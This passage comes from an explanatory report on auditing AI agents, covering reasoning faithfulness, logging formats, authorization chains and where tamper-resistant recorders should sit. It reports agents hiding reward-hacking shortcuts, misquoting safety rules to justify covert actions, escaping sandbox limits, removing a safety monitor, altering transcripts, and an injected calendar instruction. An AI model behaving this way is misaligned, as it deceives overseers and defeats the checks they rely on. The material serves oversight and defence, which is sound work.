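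Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without them, using pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer. The rate of such unfaithful pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The same Claude model did badly on the hint test, so a model's "faithfulness rate" means little without the test that produced it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, likewise concludes from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

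Reviewers may have less reasoning to read from newer models. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that they increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. Part of the cause is economic. A small model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and the small model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. The study did not find that models with more control over their reasoning text were consistently better at evading monitors.

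#### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning text

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without improving its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

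*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, solution features that often accompany shortcuts became 26% more common.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The ones it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the drop in open admissions, and anyone who took it as a sign of better behavior would have been wrong, because the total number of shortcuts rose.

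In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives of an agent that earns rewards for finishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average, training favors reasoning that finds a way around the rule, even when no grader reads that reasoning. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. In OpenAI and Apollo's 2025 tests, some models did something similar when they misquoted the safety rules in their reasoning text to justify covert actions.

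### How reasoning text helps investigators

Reasoning text is still useful evidence. In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor checked whether a coding agent had quit its tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases from the agent's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* that Google calls monitoring of reasoning text one of its most effective techniques, and avoids using the monitors' output in training to keep the technique effective. Investigators from the evaluation group METR (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning as a main source on the break-in at Hugging Face.

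A more recent test had the opposite result. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the runs with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning text. OpenAI, which published the figures, did not explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of runs. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning made the violations sound justified and a monitor from the same family of models was easily persuaded.

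These results are compatible. A coding agent can reveal a violation by writing down its plan to skip the tests, but it can also write a sincere-sounding argument for breaking a rule, which gives the monitor a reason to excuse the violation. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of text a given case will contain.

### Storing self-reports as testimony

A company should keep an AI system's self-reports, label them as testimony and check them against recorded actions. Courts and investigators treat witness statements in much the same way. They use a statement to decide where to look, and it may contain information no other source has, but they still compare it with other evidence, such as phone records.

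A company needs to keep the original reasoning text where it can get it. Some providers release only a summary written by another model, so the reviewer reads a second model's account of the reasoning. The final answer can't replace the reasoning text either, because it may omit things that appear there.

The label should state which model and version wrote the text, when it did so, whether that was before or after the action, and what question it was answering. An explanation written in December for a payment made in March should never be filed as though it dated from March.

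For the invoice agent, the checks might look like this:

| Self-report | Recorded facts to compare | A possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: "checked, no match" | The search sent and the reply received | The reply was a timeout |
| Explanation: "the country was different" | The supplier details retrieved before release | The agent never retrieved the country |
| Confidence score: 99% | Later findings on payments with the same score | 3% of them were wrong |
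| Reasoning text: "I will also search the subsidiary" | The full list of searches | The agent searched only the parent company |

Some component other than the model has to record the facts in the middle column.

Reviewers should look at the actions before they read the agent's reasons. A company can run two automated monitors, one that is given only the actions and one that is also given the reasoning, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. This rule would have missed no more than 19% of the violating runs in the British simulation, and it would have missed no more than 5% of the tricks in OpenAI's 2025 test. It would also produce more false alarms, which take people's time.

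Checking a random sample of a system's summaries can show how far to trust the rest. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no mismatch, the true rate of false summaries is probably below 1%. Across 10,000 payments, that could still mean up to 100 false summaries.

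## What the system must record, and when

A reviewer can compare an agent's summary with the facts only if the system recorded those facts while the agent was working. Many of them soon disappear because the screening service replaces its list, an engineer edits the prompt, or someone corrects a supplier's address. The company therefore has to decide in advance which events trigger an entry, what each entry holds, and how a reviewer will find related entries.

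### What triggers an entry

A workable rule is to write a log entry whenever information enters or leaves the model, and whenever a person or program decides what the agent may do.

For the invoice agent, the system makes the first entry when an invoice arrives. This entry contains either the document or the location of the original plus a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. The system makes the next entry when the agent starts work. It identifies the model, its settings and the version of the prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions.

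The system should record both the name of the model that a program requested and the name of the model that answered. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, has a separate field for each in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. In the document's examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613", a more specific version. A company that records only the requested name may not notice when the provider serves a different version under that name.

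If the agent looks something up, the entry should record the text the model received, or at least the exact version of the document. The OpenTelemetry field for data sources identifies a database or a document collection, so a reviewer could not learn from it which supplier's file the agent read or what the file contained that day.

The system must record each tool call twice, once just before it sends the request and once when the reply arrives. If it made only one entry at the end, a crash before then would leave no trace of a payment that the bank may already have made. It must also record errors, timeouts and every repeated attempt. Recording each attempt separately differs from ordinary monitoring practice. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that one OpenTelemetry entry for a model call should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, which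 gives an accurate measure of how long the user waited. But if the first payment request succeeded and only its reply was lost, the retry may have paid the supplier twice, so an auditor needs to see both attempts.

Policy checks are rules, such as "hold any near match", that ordinary software applies to an action the agent proposes. The entry for each check records the rule, its version, the facts it was applied to and the result. The system should record refusals as well as permissions, because an agent that keeps trying to pay a blocked supplier is worth investigating even if no payment goes through.

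When a person approves or overrides something, the system records who they are, what they decided and why, along with a copy of what was on the screen. It records the agent's closing message last, labelled as a self-report.

Every entry also needs a time and a sequence number. Clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the gap between two events, so the times alone may make a search appear to come after the payment it was supposed to clear. A single recorder can avoid this by numbering entries in order, at least for the events it records.

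### The record of one decision

In this invented example of the record for a single invoice, the agent finds a near match and holds the payment, and a human reviewer then releases it.

| No. | Time | What the entry holds | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Invoice 4471 from Karim Textiles for €18,200, with the file's fingerprint | What did the agent have to deal with? |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Model version B, prompt version 14, authority from the payments manager for sums up to €25,000 | Which system was running, and for whom? |
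| 3 | 10:02:14 | The supplier's file as the model received it, including the address | What did the agent know? |
| 4 | 10:02:15 | Search sent: "Karim Textiles", minimum score 85 | Did it search for the right party? |
| 5 | 10:02:17 | Reply: that morning's list, one near match with a score of 91, and the listed company's address | Did the search work, and was the list current? |
| 6 | 10:02:17 | Rule 7, "hold any near match"; result: hold | Was the safeguard in force? |
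| 7 | 10:40:03 | Copy of the review screen: both names and the score, but no addresses | Did the reviewer see what mattered? |
| 8 | 10:40:09 | M. Silva overrides the hold; reason: "different company" | Who decided, and why? |
| 9 | 10:40:10 | Payment request sent to the bank, with the account number | Did the checks come first, and who gets the money? |
| 10 | 10:40:12 | The bank accepts and returns its own reference number | Did the payment happen? |
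| 11 | 10:40:13 | The agent's message: "Reviewed and released" | What did the agent report? |

The agent's message is accurate, and a record of the approval alone would show no problem. Entry 7 shows that Silva approved in six seconds and had no addresses to compare, so nothing on the screen could have shown that the two companies were different. Silva may have already known the supplier, and an auditor can ask. But it is probably more useful to correct the screen, which left out the addresses, the one detail the agent had retrieved for both companies.

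A copy of the screen proves what the reviewer could have seen, but not whether Silva read it. The six seconds are only weak evidence of that.

### Linking the entries

A busy agent works on many invoices at once, so the log mixes entries from different jobs. To separate them, the harness creates a trace identifier at the start of each job and attaches it to every entry from that job. OpenTelemetry calls each step of a job a span. Each span includes its own identifier and that of its parent, the step that started it.

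The identifiers are long strings. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the manual for a service that relays requests to AI models, specifies 32 characters for a trace and 16 for a parent span, with each character being one of 16 symbols. That allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ trace identifiers, so if the software picks them at random, two jobs will almost never share one. A program can send its identifiers with a request, and Cloudflare's service then links its own entries to the sender's.

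With these links, software can draw a job as a tree. In an example from Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a research agent calls a model, searches documents, calls the model again and then hands over to a writing agent, whose steps branch off from the handover. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, contrasts this tree with a conventional monitor's report, which shows only that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds.

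A parent link shows that one step started another, but it doesn't show that the model relied on a particular search result. Ojewale and colleagues similarly acknowledge that audit trails in general establish the order of events but not their causes.

Links also break easily. In the invoice example, the review happened 38 minutes later, probably in a different program. If that program does not pass on the trace identifier, entries 7 and 8 will not be linked to any job, so it is sensible to put the invoice number in every entry as well.

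#### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

A shared format would let an auditor read records from different vendors without learning each one's vocabulary. Apart from formal standards work such as ISO/IEC 24970, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the obvious candidate, but they are unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of August 21. In early December, Holloran found everything in the repository still marked "Development", which means that field names can change.

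Some field names have already changed. Greptime (2026), a database company that compiled the version history, notes that the field for the model's provider changed from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". An auditor who searches several years of records for only the new name will miss the older entries and might conclude that the records have a gap. Storing the format version with each entry prevents this.

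The defaults are a bigger problem for auditors. Instrumentation that follows the conventions leaves out the messages to and from the model and the details of tool calls unless someone turns content capture on. For the invoice agent, a default trace would show that it called a search tool and how long the call took, but not the name it searched for or the message that carried the reply to the model. There are decent reasons to leave this content out, since prompts often contain personal data and can be too big for monitoring systems to store. But it means that a company doesn't get an audit trail just by installing a tracing product.

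Tracing systems may also sample, keeping only some of the traces. The conventions specify which fields a program should supply at the start of a span, because those fields can help the software decide whether to keep the span. A 10% sample is enough to find out why a service is slow, but it would leave nine in ten payments with no record.

### Events before the agent runs

The eleven entries show that version B handled the invoice, but not why version B was in service. Someone chose the model, tested it and put it live, perhaps months earlier. Ojewale and colleagues designed their framework mainly for this longer history, which begins with events that most companies cannot see.

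| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, the decision to release |
| Choice of base model | Exact version, how the company obtained it, restrictions on use, the responsible owner |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Training data or prompt versions, test results and what the tests covered, known limitations |
| Deployment | What went live, where and for which users, the settings, who can change it or roll it back |
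| Monitoring | Use, drift in behaviour, triggered safeguards, incidents and what people did about them |

The company with the invoice agent would fill in the last four rows and depend on the model's developer for the first.

The system records approvals, waivers and attestations in the same stream as these technical events. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, usually for a limited time or scope, and an attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the licences are in order. Each entry includes an owner, a rationale, the model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

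Suppose the compliance department had let version B go live before anyone tested it on foreign names, on condition that it screened only domestic suppliers. A reviewer investigating B's 34 wrong payments could check that waiver against the supplier details to see whether the condition was met. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest sector-specific profiles that add requirements to the basic format, such as an approval before a deployment counts as complete. Software could then check for the approval automatically.

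The architecture has three layers. Emitters are small pieces of code, attached to training tools, deployment systems and running services, that produce an entry when something happens. An append-only store accepts new entries but no edits, and links each entry to the previous one in a hash chain so that later changes can be detected. An auditor's interface lets reviewers check the chain, filter the entries into a timeline for one model or deployment, compare versions and export a selection as evidence. Exports can also generate entries, which leaves a record of who looked at what.

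#### What the Python library demonstrated

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this can work. One component attaches to a common training tool with a few lines of code and records the start and end of training, test results and saved versions. Another runs in a web service and records each request and response. Managers use a command-line program to enter the owner, scope and rationale of an approval, which the program writes to the same file. A checking function recomputes the hash chain and reports the first mismatch.

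This shows that technical and human events can share one record without much new code. The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements of speed or storage. No auditor or investigator tried to answer a real question with the library. For its bank and hospital scenarios, the paper only reasons through what a trail would have contained, and it leaves studies of how people use such records to future research.

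Agents would also need more than the library provides. The paper's event types cover training, deployment and requests to a model but not individual tool calls, and its core fields identify the model, dataset and deployment but don't include an identifier for each job. A developer could add a tool-call event and a job identifier. For privacy, the web component stores fingerprints of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. A reviewer can use a fingerprint to confirm that a saved copy of the sanctions query is genuine, but can't recover the query from the fingerprint if nobody saved a copy.

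### On whose authority the agent acted

An agent holds credentials that let it search, read files or send money. Logs usually record which credential it used, but that is often not enough to determine who the agent was acting for or what that person had requested.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on this problem. It treats the tool call as the point to control and record, because that is when a model's plan turns into an action. The chain of authority behind each call runs from a person to the company that operates the agent, then to the main agent, perhaps to a sub-agent that does part of the job, and finally to the tool.

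They give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The main agent passes the job to a sub-agent, which finds a flight for $847 and charges the user's card. The payment service can verify the sub-agent's credential and may enforce a spending limit. Under current standards, however, the credential does not include the user's request or the steps by which authority passed to the sub-agent. They call this an attribution gap, where a call passes every formal check but nobody can trace it to a task a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate.

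To close the gap, the record of a tool call needs some fields that a conventional log lacks:

- The purpose, meaning the task or instruction that the call serves.
- The chain of authority as it stood at that moment, with its limits and expiry.
- The policy decision, including the rule that matched, any risk score and whether a person approved.
- The origin of the information that led to the call.

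The agent fields that OpenTelemetry published before the conventions moved cover the agent's name, version and model, and include none of these four.

The system must record each policy decision when it is made. If the payments manager's limit rises from €25,000 to €50,000 in June, a reviewer who looks up the current limit in July will find nothing wrong with a €40,000 payment from May, even though it exceeded the limit at the time.

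The origin of the information matters because outsiders can plant instructions in what an agent reads. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to fetch the salary and email it. A separate control refuses both steps because the user had only authorized the assistant to read the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. The entry for the refusal includes the matched rule and the source of the request, so the user can see what happened and contest it. An invoice could contain a similar planted sentence, saying that its sender has already passed screening. Without the origin in the record, a reviewer would see a payment made without a search and have little way to tell why.

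Digital signatures can strengthen these entries by showing that the holder of a particular key delegated some authority, but they can't show that the person understood or wanted the specific action that followed. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography won't solve this. Having a person approve the important steps helps, if the screen shows what they need to understand each one.

### Records in several organizations

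The company, the model's provider, the screening service and the bank each hold part of the invoice record, and each has reasons not to open its logs to the others.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that organizations exchange signed pointers. The model provider, for example, could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless fields such as the model version and a fingerprint of the relevant file. The company using the model stores this pointer. In a dispute, an auditor can find the entry in the provider's log and check that it matches the pointer, but only if the auditor has the right to see the log and the provider has kept the entry.

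Authority is harder to pass between organizations than pointers are. Surapani and colleagues compared three set-ups. The first two, a tool server within one company and Amazon's Bedrock agent platform, each have a log under one custodian, but neither carries the human sponsor's identity with each call. In the third, one company's agent hands a job to another company's agent. Each side verifies only its neighbour, and nothing links their logs. The researchers assembled this third case from the capabilities of published protocols because they found no documented implementation in the literature.

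For now, a simpler option is for the invoice company to send its own trace identifier or invoice number with every outside request, save the reference number that comes back, and state in its contracts how long the other party will keep the matching record.

### Missing entries

Coverage is the share of relevant events that the record captures. Nobody can calculate it from the record alone, because the record doesn't show how many events are missing.

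An audit trail can have gaps because a program crashes before it saves an entry, a disk fills up, or a developer adds a tool and forgets to connect it to the recorder. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers must also find suitable places in each agent framework to attach the code that produces entries, test it and maintain it as the framework changes. This takes so much time that the project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work. A gateway, which relays requests to models, records only what passes through it, as Wang points out, so it misses local tools and any call that takes another route.

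Sequence numbers reveal only some gaps. If the numbers in the invoice table jumped from 6 to 8, a reviewer would know that the recorder had issued number 7 and that the entry was lost or removed. But if the review program never reported to the recorder, the next event would have become number 7 and the series would look complete. Entries lost from the end also leave no jump, so a reviewer can't detect the loss from the numbers unless the recorder regularly reports its latest number somewhere else.

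To find events that never got a number, the company has to reconcile its record with an outside one, such as the bank's list of payments. Suppose the bank lists 10,000 payments and the company finds search entries for 9,900 of them, so coverage is 99%. Reviewers check those 9,900 searches and find 10 that used the wrong name. Because the other 100 payments have no search entry, the share of all payments that went out without adequate screening could be anywhere from 0.1%, if those 100 all had proper searches, to 1.1%, if none did, which is a factor of 11.

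The 100 may not resemble the rest, because the network fault that stopped the recorder may also have stopped the search.

The agent may still have run some or all of the 100 searches missing from the record, because the recorder can miss events that happened. The screening service's own list of queries can often settle the question. If the service received a query for the payment, the recorder lost the entry. If it did not, the agent probably never searched, though the service's list may also have gaps. Some events, such as the agent reading a file on the company's own server, leave no outside record, so the company has only its own.

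#### The Copilot gap

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can answer questions from a company's files, turned out to have a gap of this kind. Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files Copilot used. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that a user could get Copilot to use a file's contents without the file's name appearing in the audit entry. An employee planning to take confidential documents could have read them through Copilot without the log showing which ones.

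Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, found the problem by chance and reported it. Microsoft fixed it that August. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, Microsoft said it would not tell customers, so Korman published the details.

Neither sequence numbers nor a count of entries would have revealed this gap, because the entry existed and only the file name was missing. For the period before the fix, a file's absence from the Copilot log doesn't prove that nobody read it, but a company that never heard of the gap would have no reason to doubt the log.

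A company can catch such faults by carrying out a known action and checking whether the log records it. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, did this with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Its researchers had noticed that changes to some agent settings did not produce the expected entries, so they carried out administrative actions that Microsoft documents as logged, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and searched the log. Four types of action were missing. Microsoft changed the logging after their report in September 2025, but the researchers later still did not see two of the four logged consistently. One successful test is evidently not enough, so a company should repeat the test after every update. The invoice company could send a made-up invoice through the agent each week and check for all the entries it expects.

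### How many deployed agents keep such records

Few figures have been published. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability.

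That inference goes too far because the survey counted organizations, not deployments, and required traceability "across all environments". A bank that can trace every payment agent but not an experimental chatbot would be in the 72%. But tracing an action to a person is only part of a good record, so the share of organizations that could also produce the query, the reply and the policy decision may well be lower than 28%.

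Audit log coverage often depends on settings and contracts as well as on the tools an organization buys. Microsoft logs Copilot activity automatically for organizations that have auditing switched on, but bills separately for audit logs of AI applications from other companies. If an organization with auditing on used Copilot and another company's assistant without paying for the additional logs, its Microsoft audit log would be fairly complete for Copilot but have no entries for the other assistant, however heavily staff used it.

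## Where the recorder sits

An AI system can produce its own audit trail without the model writing any of it. The invoice system consists of the model, the harness, the search and payment tools, the storage and the people who run them. The recorder, the component that writes the audit trail, can be in any part of this system that the model does not control. The model is the party under review, and a record is weak evidence if that party can write or change it.

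The recorder can still copy the model's self-reports into the record as they appear, provided the model has no means of editing them later.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for this sort of component since 1972, when James Anderson wrote the "Computer Security Technology Planning Study" for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program, and allows only the authorized ones. Any mechanism that does this job has to meet three conditions:

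- Programs always have to go through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

A reference monitor can refuse an action, whereas a recorder only writes it down. The conditions a reference monitor must meet also suit a recorder, because an agent that can avoid the recorder, change it or exploit a bug in it can act without leaving a reliable trace.

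If the harness holds the bank credential and writes an entry before it sends any payment request, the agent cannot pay anyone without leaving an entry. But if the credential is in a file the agent can read, the agent can write a short script that calls the bank directly, and the harness may record only that a script ran. Surapani and colleagues apply the same condition to authorization. They want software to check each tool call as it happens instead of trusting a broad credential the agent received at the start.

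Closing every other route is hard. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have direct internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* describes how they got it by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. A recorder that covered only the approved route would not have recorded that traffic.

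Protection from tampering means that the agent cannot edit or forge entries or switch the recorder off. The OpenAI agents that removed a safety monitor and silenced alerts show a real risk that an agent will switch the recorder off, and the Hugging Face incident involved altered transcripts. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that many harnesses let the model run commands on the machine. If the recorder saves its file on that machine under the same user account, one such command can delete it.

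In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published a voluntary guide, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24 (2026), the guide recommends making logs tamper-resistant and keeping monitoring tools out of the agent's reach.

A harness is usually too large and changes too often to test completely, but a recorder can be much smaller. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes an open-source recorder of about 5,300 lines of Python that needs no other packages to run. A careful programmer could read that in a few days, though the recorder also depends on the Python interpreter and the operating system. Because the recorder runs inside the agent's own software, it meets the condition on size better than the one on tampering.

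A language model cannot meet the size condition, because nobody can test its behavior completely. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* recommends a "guardian agent", a tool that uses both AI and fixed rules to watch other agents. Such a tool could help people read the record, but ordinary code should write it. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that several companies and industry groups also called for a deterministic layer of control in their submissions to NIST. They want at least one such layer outside the model, meaning software that always gives the same answer to the same input.

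### Four possible placements

| Recorder | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its summary of the work and its stated reasons | Anything it omits, gets wrong or never had in its context | The model, and anyone who can plant text in what it reads |
| The harness | The exact text entering and leaving the model, tool calls, errors, refusals | What a script did once it was running; whether the bank really paid | The company's engineers, and the agent if it can run commands on the same machine |
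| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Requests and replies on that route, and the rules it applied | The model's context, local files, other routes | The gateway's administrators |
| The receiving system, such as the bank | Requests that arrived by any route, and their results | Searches elsewhere, attempts that never arrived, reasons | The receiving organization's staff |

The model's record is easy to confuse with the harness's. IT Brew reports advice to configure "agents or orchestration platforms" to save their outputs to a plain text file at each stage of a task. That file is a harness log if the platform copies each output as it appears, and a self-report if the agent writes it. The two might look the same, but a sentence planted in an invoice could change what the agent writes in a self-report.

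The harness has the fullest record of what led to a decision, but that record misses detail when the agent runs its own programs. If the agent writes a script that screens 40 suppliers, the harness may log one command and whatever the script prints, while the screening service logs 40 queries.

A gateway captures all 40 if the script has to go through it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October guide recommends letting an agent reach only approved addresses and routing any access it needs through a monitored gateway. A gateway is also a good place to apply rules such as "hold any near match". Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should make and record authorization decisions, so that they do not depend on the model's reasoning. For the gateway to capture everything, the network has to block every other route. Missing limits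 on outgoing traffic were one of the four weaknesses that NVIDIA's security testers typically found in agents they exploited.

When an agent makes a payment, the bank's record is the best evidence that money moved, and neither the agent nor the company's engineers can edit it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating the agent's account as a claim. This advice works less well if the receiving system is the company's own database, because its administrators may also run the agent, or the agent may have permission to change the database's log.

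The receiving system also records the credential it received, but that may not identify who used it. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often give agents their own passwords and keys, which can make an agent's actions look like a person's. A guide by six national cybersecurity agencies describes how an agent with too many permissions can misuse a trusted identity, producing logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection", as quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. The invoice agent therefore needs a bank credential that no person or other program uses.

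If the company can keep only two of these records, those from the harness and the receiving systems are probably the best pair. The harness records the context of the decision, the receiving systems record the result, and different organizations control them. The gateway's record becomes more important if the agent can run its own code.

### Comparing two independent records

An auditor might compare the harness's record with those of the bank and the screening service and find the following:

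| Harness | Outside record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A search with the reply "no match" | The screening service received no such query | Someone forged the entry, or the search went to a test copy of the service |
| No payment request | The bank paid €9,600 using the agent's credential | A script or a person used the credential outside the harness |
| A payment request for the account ending 4417 | The bank paid the account ending 9052 | Something changed the request on the way, or one of the records is wrong |
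| One command | The screening service received 40 queries | The agent ran a script, which may be perfectly normal |

An auditor couldn't see any of these mismatches from the harness's record alone. The auditor can't tell from a mismatch which record is wrong, but knows where to look. To hide the €9,600 payment, someone would need to add a false entry to the company's record or remove the payment from the bank's, and the bank's staff have no obvious reason to help.

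Agreement between two records is little evidence that they are accurate if one is a copy of the other. For example, a gateway that fills its log with entries sent by the harness will repeat the harness's errors.

Two independent records can also give a rough estimate of how much is missing from both. Suppose the harness has entries for 9,900 searches and the gateway for 9,800, with 9,702 in both. The gateway captured 98% of the searches in the harness's record. If it captured 98% of all searches, the total was 9,800 ÷ 0.98, or 10,000. The two records together list 9,998 different searches, so about 2 are missing from both.

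Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. It only works if a search missing from one record is no more likely than any other search to be missing from the second record. If one network fault stopped both recorders for an hour, or the agent bypassed both, the true number could be much higher than 2.

### Who controls the records and the keys

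In accounting, separation of duties means that the clerk who approves payments cannot also keep the ledger, because one person doing both could steal money and hide the theft. Likewise, the administrator who can change the agent's model, prompt and permissions should not be able to delete its records or change how long the company keeps them. Otherwise, someone who put version B live without approval could also remove the evidence. Fujitsu's remote changes to Post Office branch data often lacked this separation.

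A small company may have only one person who understands the system. It could send its records to an outside storage service that accepts new entries but blocks deletions until a set date, and give control of the storage account to the finance director or the company's accountant.

Cloud computing adds another group of administrators, who work for the company that owns the machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a specification that uses hardware to limit their access. The processor encrypts the memory the agent runs in, so the cloud provider's administrators cannot read it. The system also produces a signed record of the software that ran, the policies in force and the tools the agent used. The record could show that an approved version of the agent ran, but not that it searched for the right supplier.

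The agent should have no permission to delete records. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the software vendor Permit.io, reports that the NSA wants a human to approve any request by an agent to delete logs or audit records. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than withholding the permission because, as NIST warns, people who receive many such requests get used to clicking "allow".

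Many recorders sign their entries with a secret key so that a reviewer can check where an entry came from. Anyone who gets the key can sign false entries, and an agent can often find keys. NVIDIA's testers repeatedly found agents with access to unencrypted secrets, and they recommend keeping secrets in a dedicated manager that the agent cannot reach. NIST notes that people often leave credentials in configuration files and logs. The recorder can do this too if it saves a whole request to the bank, including the credential, so it should remove credentials before writing the entry.

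Hiding the signing key from the agent is not enough, because an agent that can send any text to the signing service can still get a valid signature on a false entry. The service should therefore accept requests only from the recorder, and the agent should have no control over the recorder.

### The position of the US cybersecurity center

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. Its work on AI agents started with a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked the public how to ensure that agents log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Intent is the difficult part because an outside recorder can save the user's request, but the model's stated reasons remain a self-report.

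NCCoE's next proposal, the *Discussion Essay* (2026) written for a working session in May, was more cautious. It suggested preserving audit records "in a tamper-resistant manner where appropriate" and linking an agent's actions to the requests behind them, the tools used and any approvals.

The clearest statement came on October 27 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one of its requirements is a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. This is more realistic than a "tamper-proof" record, which would have to withstand tampering by anyone, including its own administrators.

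None of this is binding. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update. The center is still collecting comments and plans to publish a practical guide when the project ends.

### Drawbacks of outside recorders

The further a recorder is from the model, the less it captures of why the agent acted. A gateway might record a correct search for "Karim Textiles" but not the supplier's file, which named a subsidiary the agent should also have searched for. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities can miss planted instructions and changes in a model's behavior. Participants wanted more data from inside the AI system, which is a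 good reason to keep the harness's record alongside the outside ones.

Outside recorders also add delay if the agent has to wait for each entry. Lebanon24 cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. Assuming each entry takes 20 milliseconds, the delay would be about a fifth of a second per request and about seven hours in total. Few people would notice the delay per request in an invoice system, but it could be unacceptable in high-speed trading.

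Recorders are software and can fail. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guide calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and for checks that logging works before anyone restarts an agent. A company also has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop when its recorder does. If the recorder works 99.9% of the time and the company makes 10,000 payments at a steady rate, about 10 will fall during an outage. Stopping the agent makes those payments late, while letting it continue leaves them without log entries.

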